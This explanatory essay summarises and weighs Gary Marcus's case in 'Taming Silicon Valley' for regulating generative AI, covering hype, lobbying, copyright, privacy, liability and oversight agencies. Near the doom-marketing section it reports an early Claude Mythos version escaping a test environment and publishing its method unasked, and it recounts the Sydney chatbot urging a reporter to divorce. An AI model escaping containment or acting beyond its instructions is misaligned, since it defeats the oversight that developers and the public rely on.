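# Gary Marcus's "Taming Silicon Valley" and its case for regulating generative AI

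## The book and its charge that technology companies manipulate opinion and policy

*Taming Silicon Valley* is a short polemic about generative AI by the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, published by MIT Press in September 2024. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code from patterns it has learned in very large collections of data. Marcus argues that the companies selling this technology mislead the public and governments about what it can do and whom it harms, and he sets out what citizens should demand instead. In *Gary Marcus on fighting for a positive AI future*, the newsletter The Deep View described the book as less about science than about power, and most of it does concern companies and legislatures.

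Marcus came to AI from research on how children learn language. In his doctoral thesis, under the psychologist Steven Pinker, he studied why children say "goed" for "went" and how their learning differs from that of neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and led to today's chatbots. He is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He sold his machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, to Uber and later co-founded Robust.AI. In May 2023 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. "AI has been good to me," Marcus writes in the book's introduction, reprinted as *An Excerpt from Taming Silicon Valley*. He does not want AI development to stop, but he thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of AI.

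The book has three parts. Part I explains how generative AI works, where it fails and what harm it does. Part II describes a moral decline in Silicon Valley and how, according to Marcus, its companies manipulate public opinion and government policy. Part III sets out Marcus's demands in eleven short chapters, from data rights and liability to an AI agency and publicly funded research. An epilogue tells readers how to press for these demands.

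### Unreliable systems and unpaid costs

Marcus's case starts from the premise that generative AI cannot tell true from false. A large language model, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text, and Marcus holds that predicting well is different from understanding. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, he gave Leah Hoffmann of *Communications of the ACM* an example from 1998, when he trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers. The networks handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones, having learned the pattern in the examples without the rule behind it.

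Marcus thinks that today's far larger models have the same weakness, and that it causes hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. For example, one chatbot generated a claim that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta. In another passage of the book, published by the website Closer to Truth, Marcus adds that engineers know how to build these systems but cannot say what they will do at any given moment. He does not expect developers to fix this by scaling, which means improving a model by making it larger and giving it more data and computing power. He was still making that case in a February 2025 column listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page.

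His third chapter turns to immediate risks. Matt Berkowitz, a reader who posted a chapter-by-chapter summary of Marcus's book on Goodreads, lists twelve:

- deliberate disinformation
- market manipulation
- accidental misinformation
- defamation
- deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) of people who never consented to them
- faster and cheaper crime
- cyberattacks and biological weapons
- bias and discrimination
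- leaks of private data
- the taking of intellectual property without consent
- over-reliance on unreliable systems
- environmental costs

The list omits human extinction. The premise also covers some of the listed harms better than others. Defamation by chatbots and over-reliance on them are harmful because the models make mistakes, so more accurate models would cause less of this harm. But a cloned voice that fools a parent into paying a ransom does harm because the technology works. The case for regulation therefore does not depend entirely on Marcus's view of how good the models are.

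The same economic argument applies to all these risks. A negative externality is a harm that a product causes to people other than its maker and buyer. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024), an interview with Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, Marcus compared AI companies to factories that dump chemicals in the water and leave society to clean up. A teenager whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her neither sold nor bought the product that made it. Because the company does not pay for her injury, it leaves that injury out of its decisions, and so it will release a product sooner and spend less on making it safe than it would if it had to pay.

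That reasoning doesn't require anyone to have bad character, though Marcus thinks money has changed character too. His example is Microsoft, which withdrew its chatbot Tay within hours in 2016 after users had taught it to repeat Nazi slogans. In 2023 its new chatbot, Sydney, told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to divorce, but Microsoft patched the product and kept it available. By then, in Marcus's account, the company had a stake in OpenAI and was trying to win a market.

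The externality argument is harder to apply when someone outside the company uses its tool to cause harm. In a disinformation campaign, for example, someone else decides to lie, so a court or tax authority would have to decide how much of the damage to attribute to the toolmaker. Marcus says such harms will be difficult to prove, and he sees this as one reason companies are content to wait for proof.

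### Five ways of swaying opinion

One chapter of Marcus's book explains why the public and the press went along despite the large costs he describes. Fortune printed a long excerpt from it under the title *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024).

Marcus starts with overpromising, which he traces to the 1950s and 1960s. His best-known example is the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who predicted in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 2012, Sergey Brin of Google promised that everyone would have driverless cars in five years. Elon Musk promised Tesla robotaxis for 2020. The current version is to present chatbots as close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Marcus defines as AI at least as powerful and flexible as human intelligence. He cites a Microsoft paper that claimed "sparks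 of AGI" and a Reddit post in which Altman wrote that AGI had been "achieved internally". Old promises bring in money and nobody checks them later, so companies lose nothing by making new ones.

A demonstration can mislead even when every statement in it is true. In October 2019 OpenAI released a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. Marcus read the accompanying research paper and found that other people had worked out the intellectual part, the sequence of moves, years before. OpenAI's contribution was controlling the fingers, and the hand used a special cube with Bluetooth sensors inside. Google's December 2023 video for its Gemini model was more misleading. A chatbot appeared to watch a person draw and comment as the drawing took shape, but Google had assembled the scene from still images and dubbed it afterwards. Journalists including Parmy Olson worked this out, and Google conceded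 it in a blog post. Google's share price had meanwhile jumped briefly by 5 percent.

Marcus also counts talk of imminent doom as a sales technique. He says it lifts share prices by making the product sound cleverer than it is, and distracts from existing harms that the companies do not know how to fix. A related warning, that China will get to the next model first, sways officials in Washington.

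Other executives play down the harm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in late 2022 that language models had been available for four years and nobody could show a victim. Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, said in May 2023 that regulators should wait until there was "at least a little bit of harm". Marcus counters with the robocalls of January 2024, in which a fake Joe Biden urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. He compares the executives' reasoning to that of cigarette manufacturers, who kept asking for better causal studies when the evidence was already available.

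The last method is to attack critics. The investor Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" with a list of enemies and a complaint about "Communists and Luddites", which Marcus likens to Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations in the 1950s. Five weeks later another investor, Mike Solana, came close to calling an OpenAI board member an asset of the Chinese Communist Party.

Some of these examples support the charge of manipulation better than others. The Gemini video is the strongest, since Google admitted that the scene never took place as shown. The Rubik's Cube case is milder, because Marcus found the robot's limits in OpenAI's own paper. Minsky's forecast was wrong, but calling it manipulation requires some sign that he knew better. Altman soon added to his Reddit post that he was joking, which Marcus leaves out. Schwarz was stating, rather crudely, an ordinary position about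 when to regulate. Marcus describes driverless cars as still in prototype, but by August 2024 Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo was selling more than 100,000 driverless rides a week. The chapter establishes a pattern of financially motivated exaggeration, but it shows deliberate deceit in only a few cases.

### Lobbying, capture and inertia

The evidence on government policy is different because lobbyists leave records. Marcus relies on *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. The report covers the last stage of negotiations over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. By the observatory's count, the technology industry's yearly lobbying budget in Brussels rose 16 percent, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. Senior officials of the European Commission held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which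 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

The budget figure is a conservative estimate of spending on digital lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory added up the declarations of 651 companies and associations, using the lower end of any declared range, as it explained in *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). But the sum covers lobbying on all digital policy, so it overstates spending on AI by an unknown amount. The total has kept rising and reached €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time high*.

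The documents that the observatory obtained through freedom of information requests are stronger evidence of influence than records of meetings, which show only access. In March 2023 the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the bill proposed to treat systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk, the class with the strictest duties. Members reported 67 meetings on AI with lobbyists that month, the most of any month that year. Parliament later settled on lighter duties for "foundation models", the general models on which others build applications. Microsoft then asked governments to remove references to independent experts. Google and Microsoft wanted to drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, and Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

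Microsoft and OpenAI made a respectable argument that the law should follow the risk of each application and leave the underlying technology alone, since the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. The observatory answers that such a rule moves the whole burden from the few firms that build the models to the many that use them. The French government also thought the duties were too strict, and 150 European companies signed an open letter against them. The lobbying did not fully succeed, because the Act as adopted in 2024 places duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

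Early in 2025, Meta called a draft code of practice for those makers "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes in *Coded for Privileged Access*. In January 2026, the observatory and its partner LobbyControl alleged that the Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a plan to reopen the AI Act and several data laws, followed the industry's messages. The Business and Human Rights Centre reported the allegation in *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* and invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and the trade bodies to respond.

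Marcus therefore warns of two opposite failures, regulatory capture and inertia. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it was meant to restrain; in his version, the companies write the rules and use them to consolidate their power. Inertia means that no rule passes. He calls them "the twin enemies" because avoiding one can lead to the other. A legislature in a hurry to act will turn to the text that the best-staffed lobbyists have ready, while one that distrusts every such text may pass nothing. Marcus answers the claim that any regulation kills innovation with two historical examples borrowed from the Georgetown scholar Mark MacCarthy. American radio in the 1920s and aviation in the 1930s needed public rules before they could grow.

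### Reviewers and the objections of Michael Rosen

Most reviewers accepted Marcus's criticism of technology companies but had more doubts about his remedies. Kirkus Reviews gave *Taming Silicon Valley* a starred review but found some of the proposals "more hopeful than realistic". Publishers Weekly called the book "shrewd and levelheaded"; it thought the demands on privacy and artists' pay were familiar and preferred the idea of a universal basic income. Penguin Random House's page for the book reprints the New Yorker's brief notice, which is mostly neutral summary, and favourable lines that the publisher chose from Politico and the Los Angeles Review of Books.

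Two critics doubted that Marcus's proposals were politically realistic. Sue Halpern, who reviewed the book alongside several others in The New York Review of Books, wrote that a functional government might create an AI regulator, "but we in the United States do not have such a government." Jeremy Ray Jewell went further in *Book Commentary*, a review for the Arts Fuse, arguing that Marcus has no answer to popular apathy. He argues that people who download pirated software and trade their privacy for convenience will not rally to defend intellectual property, and that the resulting rules would serve those who already own most of it.

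Michael Rosen, an attorney and fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, made the fullest attack on the charge itself in the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*. He thinks Marcus overstates the harms and misplaces the blame. When Gemini drew black founding fathers of the United States, Marcus concluded that nobody knows how to make reliable guardrails. Rosen says the guardrails worked as designed but the design was bad, because Google's staff had built in their own assumptions about diversity, which they then corrected. He adds that Marcus offers little evidence that machine-made disinformation is worse than the human kind.

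Rosen's second point is strong, because Marcus shows that fakes exist and are cheap to make, but not how much they affect elections. The first point helps Marcus more than Rosen seems to notice. If the faults of AI come from the people who build it, those people are the right ones to hold responsible, and a company that can repair its product after a scandal could have tested it before. Marcus would also deny that the repair is complete. He told Hoffmann that a model trained on real-world data tends to repeat old stereotypes and cannot reliably obey an instruction not to discriminate.

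Rosen also disputes Marcus's account of lobbying. He says large AI companies mostly want regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot, and he notes that Marcus grudgingly grants that Altman seems to want it. The European record partly supports both men. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes firms that called for regulation in public but fought it in private where it affected foundation models. In 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply, but he later withdrew the threat. A company can consistently prefer no law and, failing that, a law that hurts its competitors more. Pursuing the second preference is regulatory capture, which Marcus also condemns. The two men disagree mainly about the remedy. Rosen trusts standards written by industry associations with members of every size, while Marcus objects that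 the industry cannot be trusted to police itself.

### The forecasts, and doom as marketing

Marcus accuses others of making predictions without being held to account, so his own deserve a check. He wrote in 2024 that GPT-5, OpenAI's next large model, would come late or disappoint. He also wrote that companies would struggle to put it to daily use, that competition would squeeze margins, and that OpenAI, then valued at $86 billion, might prove "the WeWork moment of AI". Investors valued WeWork, an office-rental firm, at $47 billion in early 2019, and it went bankrupt in 2023.

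OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and many users were so disappointed that the company brought back an older model within days. Marcus was right that it would be "late or disappointing", although such a broad forecast was hard to get wrong. He was also right about competition, but he was wrong about use. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT by October 2025. That month investors bought its shares at a valuation of $500 billion, nearly six times the figure he thought inflated. The company was still losing billions of dollars a year, so his point about profits remained open, but anyone who sold shares in 2024 because of the WeWork comparison missed a large gain.

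Marcus's reading of doom talk has held up less well. In 2024 he supported it by noting that dozens of technology leaders had signed a statement in May 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, yet as far as he could see none had slowed down. He told Hendrix that the worst culprit might be Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, but admitted that he did not know what Amodei believed. Hanna and Bender (2024) likewise argued in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

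Even then, the theory that alarm is good marketing fitted only some of the people involved. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research whom Marcus cites with approval against LeCun, signed the same statement, and neither had a chatbot to sell. LeCun ridiculed the idea of doom, although his employer, Meta, had as much to gain from a high share price as any other company.

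Events in 2026 cast further doubt on the theory. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. In April Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. The company also reported that an early version had escaped from a closed test environment when told to try, and had then posted its method on public websites without being asked.

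Signing an open letter is free, but withholding a product costs a company revenue. This weakens Marcus's inference, which depended on the warnings costing nothing. A sceptic can reply, with some justification, that no advertisement beats announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell, and the publicity was enormous. Anthropic says that powerful AI is coming in any case and that developers who worry about it should be among the leaders, a position that may be both convenient and sincere.

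His point about attention does not depend on anyone's motives. A family that has paid a ransom to a scammer using a cloned voice is no better off if the executives sincerely fear extinction. Hendrix also put to him the companies' defense that they fund coalitions against misinformation and support some legislation. Marcus called a million-dollar donation from a trillion-dollar company a fig leaf. Whether fear of extinction crowds out action on present harms is less clear than he assumes. Berkowitz, who shares his doubts about extinction, suggests that the alarm might do some good on balance if it leads governments to regulate the ordinary risks too.

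## Data rights, privacy, transparency and liability

Marcus first proposes four duties for AI companies: to ask permission and pay for the work they train on, protect what people tell their products, disclose how they build and test those products, and compensate the people they harm. Each duty would make companies bear burdens they now leave to others. Some duties are much easier to carry out than others, and an experiment Marcus helped run shows why.

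### The Italian plumber

Late in 2023 the film artist Reid Southen typed short prompts into a test version of the image generator Midjourney. When he named a film, such as *Avengers: Infinity War*, Midjourney returned near copies of its frames. He and Marcus then tried prompts that named neither a film nor a character, and they report in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that these still produced Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and many others. The single word "screencap" produced what looked like stills from real films. They found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks, and Midjourney banned every account Southen opened. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, behaved similarly. In the example Marcus gave Hendrix, a user asks for an Italian plumber and gets Mario, the Nintendo character.

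The two men looked for prompts that made image generators copy and did not report how many prompts failed. Their results therefore prove that the generators can copy without being asked to, but don't show how often they do. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware soon got similar results, as Marcus noted in *The potential GenAI copyright infringement*.

An image generator cannot identify the training images behind its Mario because it keeps no record linking its output to particular files. During training, a program slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, after each batch of examples. The finished model contains these weights but not the pictures, and it uses the weights together to make each new image.

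The source of a generated image is hard even to define. One test is to leave a picture out of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. But the web has thousands of pictures of Mario, and leaving out any one would change almost nothing, so by this test no single picture is the source, even though together they obviously are.

Marcus and Southen worry more about obscure artists, whose work a user would not recognise. They cite a wildlife photographer whose picture of an otter is reproduced by a model as if it were new. A reader objected under the article that models memorise images that appear many times in their training data, so a photograph that appears once is fairly safe. Research on Stable Diffusion, another image generator, mostly supports the reader. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 of the most duplicated images in its training data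 and recovered near copies of only about a hundred.

Text is easier to trace. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released OLMoTrace, which searches a model's training data within seconds for passages that match its output word for word. The tool works because the institute, unlike the large companies, publishes its training data. It finds only identical wording, and the passages it finds may not be what led the model to its answer.

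### Consent and payment

Data rights would require a company to get permission before training on someone's work and to pay for it. Marcus gave the fullest version in his written *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), sent a month after he testified. He argued that copyrighted work should be available for training only if its owner opts in. "If you train on it, you buy a license to it," he wrote. He also suggested a deadline of perhaps three years, after which any system that could not identify and pay its sources would lose legal access to copyrighted material. If Congress had adopted that rule at once, it would have taken effect in mid-2026, and none of the leading chatbots could have complied.

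The book models payment on music royalties, according to a reader's summary on its Goodreads page. A streaming service collects subscriptions, counts how often people play each song and divides the money accordingly. Mind Matters (2024) quotes the engineer Robert Marks, who thinks something similar could work for generative AI but concedes that nobody can trace every output. Without an equivalent of play counts, a company could pay a flat fee for each work or divide a fund by the amount of material each owner supplied. Both methods are workable, but they would pay as much for a blurry holiday photo as for a drawing that thousands of users copy.

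Getting consent is also difficult in practice. David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, admitted that his company had not asked artists for permission, and said that no registry exists for tracing a picture on the internet to its owner. Open Future's *Copyright has a discovery problem* (2024) discusses the same remark. Even if Nintendo refused permission for every image it owns, a model would still learn what Mario looks like from fan art, product photographs and other people's screenshots. To prevent this, a developer would have to search the training data for pictures of Mario, regardless of who posted them.

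Rosen rejects the premise in his Washington Free Beacon review, arguing that models, with rare exceptions, produce new work in the style of existing work, much as human authors draw on their predecessors. The law professors Lemley and Ouellette agree in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* that infringing copies are rare. Rosen is probably right about most outputs, and the Mario experiment doesn't contradict him. But Marcus mainly objects that companies copied the work to train on it, and that objection stands even if no output resembles an original.

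### The copyright cases

American courts decide most of these disputes under fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied fair use to AI training in the same week and disagreed about the comparison Rosen draws. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, likened training on books to teaching schoolchildren to write. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected that comparison because no child can produce countless competing books. Chhabria still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs offered too little evidence of lost sales, but he expected authors with better evidence to win in many cases.

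Alsup found that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the piracy, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. This is the closest thing yet to the royalty Marcus wants, and it did not require anyone to trace an output, because the lawyers had lists of the pirated files and could pay the same sum for each book. But Anthropic paid for how it had acquired the books. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys one copy of each book and scans it owes authors nothing more. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, opposes even this distinction, arguing in a brief in another AI case that basing fair use on where data came from would threaten uses that benefit the public.

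By September 2026 copyright owners had brought 142 AI cases in the United States, according to *Big AI to humanity* by Butterick (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them. On 1 September the Department of Justice sided with the companies in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), submitted to the New York judge hearing the case that the *New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI. The department argued that training is generally fair use and that compulsory licensing would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage, as Albanese (2026) reported in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. It also disputed the market dilution theory on which Chhabria had relied, which holds that large numbers of machine-made books can harm authors even if none of the books copies a sentence.

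The statement is not binding, as Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) points out. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that it surprised key agencies. The administration has also told Congress to leave fair use to the courts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That makes a federal law like the one Marcus proposed unlikely for now.

Marcus responds to the argument about competitiveness by saying that companies can afford licences. In the book's introduction, he quotes OpenAI telling the British House of Lords that it could not train leading models without copyrighted material, and he notes that it never mentioned paying for any. Anthropic stayed competitive after its settlement, but that was a single payment for half a million books. A licence for everything on the web would cost far more, and that would be harder on a start-up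 than on OpenAI.

None of this settles who is liable for a generated picture of Mario. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, explains that the government separates training from any infringing output. Even if OpenAI won completely on training, Nintendo could still sue over the picture. Marcus and Southen predicted that film studios might bring such suits, and in June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over images of characters such as Darth Vader. A studio that wins such a case can collect damages and force the company to block its characters. The wildlife photographer might never learn of a copy and probably could not afford to sue over one. So far the remedy favours large copyright owners. Jewell made the same complaint about stronger intellectual property rules. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, warns that stretching copyright to fit generative AI could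 fail to secure consent, credit or payment for the people it is supposed to protect.

### Privacy

The demand for privacy covers what people tell AI systems and what their devices collect about them. Marcus warns in the book's introduction that ChatGPT "will silently upload everything you type", and that the keystrokes many employers record could train the software that replaces their staff. The Goodreads summary also mentions cars that log their drivers' routes and messages, and chatbots that have shown one user's conversation to another. Models can also leak their training data. In a 2023 experiment cited by Marcus and Southen, Milad Nasr and colleagues got language models to output private email addresses and telephone numbers.

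Sam Altman accepted part of this demand at the U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he said that people should be able to opt out of having their data used for training and to delete it easily. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how that would work for information scraped from the open web, Altman replied that he had meant only what users type into the system. His version leaves out everything that other people have posted about someone, and it requires users to object, whereas Marcus wants companies to ask first.

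Even if a company deletes a user's conversation from its servers, it also cannot simply remove the conversation's effect on a model already trained on it. Marcus and Southen make the same point about images. Because a neural network is not a database, they write, the only sure way to remove an image is to retrain the model without it.

Privacy can also conflict with the other duties. The *New York Times* wanted records of what users had asked and received to show how often a chatbot copies articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had erased, and the order remained in force until September. Nintendo would need the same kind of evidence to find out how many people ask for a picture of a plumber and receive one of Mario.

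In his interview with Hendrix, Marcus guessed that OpenAI would fail to earn enough from businesses and would become a surveillance company. It has not become one in the form he described, which included selling data to governments. But early in 2026 it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, after Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI did not have an advertising-based model. The company says it does not sell conversations to advertisers, but it now has a commercial reason to analyse them. Marcus thinks this kind of incentive is how social media went wrong.

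United States law on these issues is patchy. Ossoff pointed out in 2023 that the country had no national privacy law, and at the end of 2025 it still had none. Regulators can act only where older laws apply. In January 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling drivers' precise locations without proper consent, and the company accepted a five-year ban on giving such data to consumer reporting agencies.

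### Five kinds of transparency

In the chapter that Big Think reprinted as *Big tech fails transparency test*, Marcus asks for five kinds of disclosure:

- **Data:** a list of what a system trained on, detailed enough for anyone to see which copyrighted works it includes
- **Algorithms:** an explanation when, for example, a driverless car crashes or a bank's software refuses a loan
- **Sources:** labels that tell people when a machine made what they are reading or watching
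- **Environment and labour:** figures on energy, water and emissions, and the working conditions of the people who label data
- **Corporate conduct:** what a company knows about the risks of its own products, with a public database of incidents

His example for the last is the Ford Pinto. Ford knew that the car's fuel tank might explode in a rear collision and did not tell the public.

Companies could provide most of this if they chose to. Explanations of algorithms are the exception, because engineers often do not know why a large model produced a given answer. Marcus says a society that took the matter seriously would wait for better technology, which would in effect keep today's models out of decisions such as lending.

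A list of training data would let Nintendo confirm that its pictures of Mario were used, which it can now only infer from the output. The list would not connect any one output to any one picture. Despite its name, "source transparency" would not do so either. It would label an image of Mario as machine-made without showing that he had been copied.

Marcus relies on a transparency index by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, who scored ten companies out of 100 in 2023. Meta came top with 54, a failing grade. The average fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had revised their criteria, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In 2025 Midjourney tied for last place at 14 points, while IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies are secretive mostly by choice.

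Legislators have gone further on transparency than on payment. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks large developers to name the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by volume. Nintendo might find a fan site on such a list, but the list wouldn't identify particular pictures. European law also lets developers mine public web pages unless the owner has objected in machine-readable form, whereas Marcus proposes an opt-in rule.

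California has required developers to publish a shorter summary since January 2026, including whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law just before it took effect, arguing that it forced developers to give away trade secrets. The two federal transparency bills that Marcus praised in the book lapsed when Congress ended its session in January 2025.

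Mandatory disclosure can also fall short. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that current rules often miss their aims because their drafters pay too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Marcus partly anticipates this problem, writing that a label that lists a model's data as "various" would be as useless as one that lists a Boeing's parts as "various, U.S. and abroad".

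### Liability, and whether lawsuits could replace regulation

Liability would make a company pay for harm its product causes. Marcus told senators in 2023 that it should extend to indirect harm, such as mass-produced misinformation or cybercrime committed with a company's tools. He also wanted AI output to carry watermarks so that investigators could trace it to the system that made it. Even with a watermark, it would still be unclear how much of a fraudster's damage the toolmaker should pay for.

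At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether liability might be enough. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, alone or in a class action. Marcus answered that this would make many lawyers rich and take too long, since litigation can last a decade or more. Hawley asked whether he thought lawsuits would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways they would. Marcus did not want to take lawsuits off the table, but said the law had gaps. For instance, nobody knew whether Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also protected chatbots. Hawley said Congress could easily fix that.

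The argument over liability and regulation resumed in September 2026, when the investor Joe Lonsdale gave an interview calling for AI companies to be liable for the damage they do and attacking regulation. Another investor, David Sacks, shared it with his followers. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agreed about liability but said the case against regulation did not follow, because aviation has and needs both. According to Marcus, Hawley had also come to want both by then.

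The record since 2023 favours Hawley on speed. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Seven months later a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims proceed, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle. It had already barred minors from open-ended chats, under pressure from such suits and from regulators. Congress was slower. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in June 2023 to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it that December. Copyright litigation fits Marcus's description better. The *New York Times* sued in December 2023, and its case was only heading into the summary judgment phase in September 2026.

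Marcus makes a stronger case that existing law has gaps. He told Hendrix that defamation law usually depends on intent, which a machine does not have. In May 2025 a Georgia judge applied existing defamation law and dismissed a claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. The reporter who received the false statement had not believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could not show that the company was at fault. But Marcus overstates the point when he writes that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation, because Garcia got a settlement under ordinary product law.

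Aviation shows that liability and regulation can coexist, which is enough to answer Lonsdale, but it does not show how much of each is right for AI. It also shows that lawsuits can harm an industry. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old, because litigation had helped bring production close to collapse.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works poorly when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is spread thinly or hard to trace. Neither problem applies to Nintendo, which can recognise Mario, identify the company responsible and pay its lawyers. Voters misled by many fake articles cannot recognise the harm, trace it to a company or pay for a lawsuit. Senator Amy Klobuchar doubted that small newspapers could keep up with the suits they would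 need to bring (WorkLife, 2023). Rules that apply before release, such as those Marcus wants an agency to enforce, would address harms like these that lawsuits cannot.

Hawley's idea of a federal right to sue became a bill in September 2025, when he and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. The EU has gone further with a directive that covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove a defect but not negligence. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not defamation by a chatbot or the copying of an artist's work.

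## Independent oversight and a dedicated AI agency

Lawsuits start after someone has been hurt, and Marcus wants people whom the developers neither employ nor control to examine AI systems before that happens. "We... need checks and balances," he writes in the book. He wants this independent oversight in layers, with several separate checks before and after release, so that one failure does not defeat them all. An AI agency, a standing public body with its own experts and legal powers, would run most of these checks.

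### How the layers would work

Marcus's model for AI oversight is commercial aviation. He told a Seattle audience after the November 2024 election that airliners are safer than cars because there are separate rules for designing, testing and maintaining planes and for investigating accidents, GeekWire reported.

For AI, the process would begin by giving outside scientists access to a model before its public release. Marcus gave a technical reason for this at the May 2023 Senate hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed accuracy labels for AI, like nutrition labels on food. Marcus supported them but said that a test score means little to someone who doesn't know what the model trained on. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a high score would not show how it handles a new question. Only the company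 knows what is in the data, so it must either disclose this or give scientists access.

Marcus next proposes a review before wide release, modelled on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The developer would make a safety case, an argument that the model's benefits outweigh its harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would judge it. If they were not persuaded, the company would not get a licence. Marcus told Senator John Kennedy that when a company introduces something to a hundred million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it".

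This check matters most for irreversible decisions. Meta, for example, lets anyone download many of its models and cannot take back the copies. Marcus complained in Seattle that Meta's leaders had made that choice for everyone and that China was using the models.

Reviewers cannot foresee everything people will do with a model, so Marcus also wants checks after release. He gave the senators the example of AutoGPT, a program that let a language model write code and use the internet with little supervision. In his account, outsiders built it within weeks of OpenAI releasing plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to other software. A review of ChatGPT as a simple chatbot would have missed the security risk. He therefore proposed a monitoring agency with authority to recall products.

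Outside audits would catch harms that appear only once organisations use a model. Marcus said in Seattle that employers use language models to decide whom to interview, that the models are biased, and that nobody has a way to find out how much this affects applicants. A reviewer examining the model before release has no applicants to study. A drug's harms can also become clear only after approval. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

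A national agency would bring this information together. A biased hiring tool and a security breach may involve the same model, but today complaints about them go to different offices. Marcus has suggested calling the agency the Federal AI Administration.

Marcus would also create an International Civil AI Organization, named after the United Nations body for aviation, because models cross borders. Senator Dick Durbin pointed out at the hearing that an American agency would have no power over AI from abroad. Marcus said the diplomacy was beyond his expertise, but he thought companies might support global rules because training a large model takes a lot of money and energy, and none of them wants to train a different one for each of 190 countries. Altman agreed that global standards were needed. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and said that American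 influence over the supply of AI chips could bring other countries in. The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker for the models themselves, because inspectors can weigh uranium but can't track a model the same way, since it is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

### The argument for an agency

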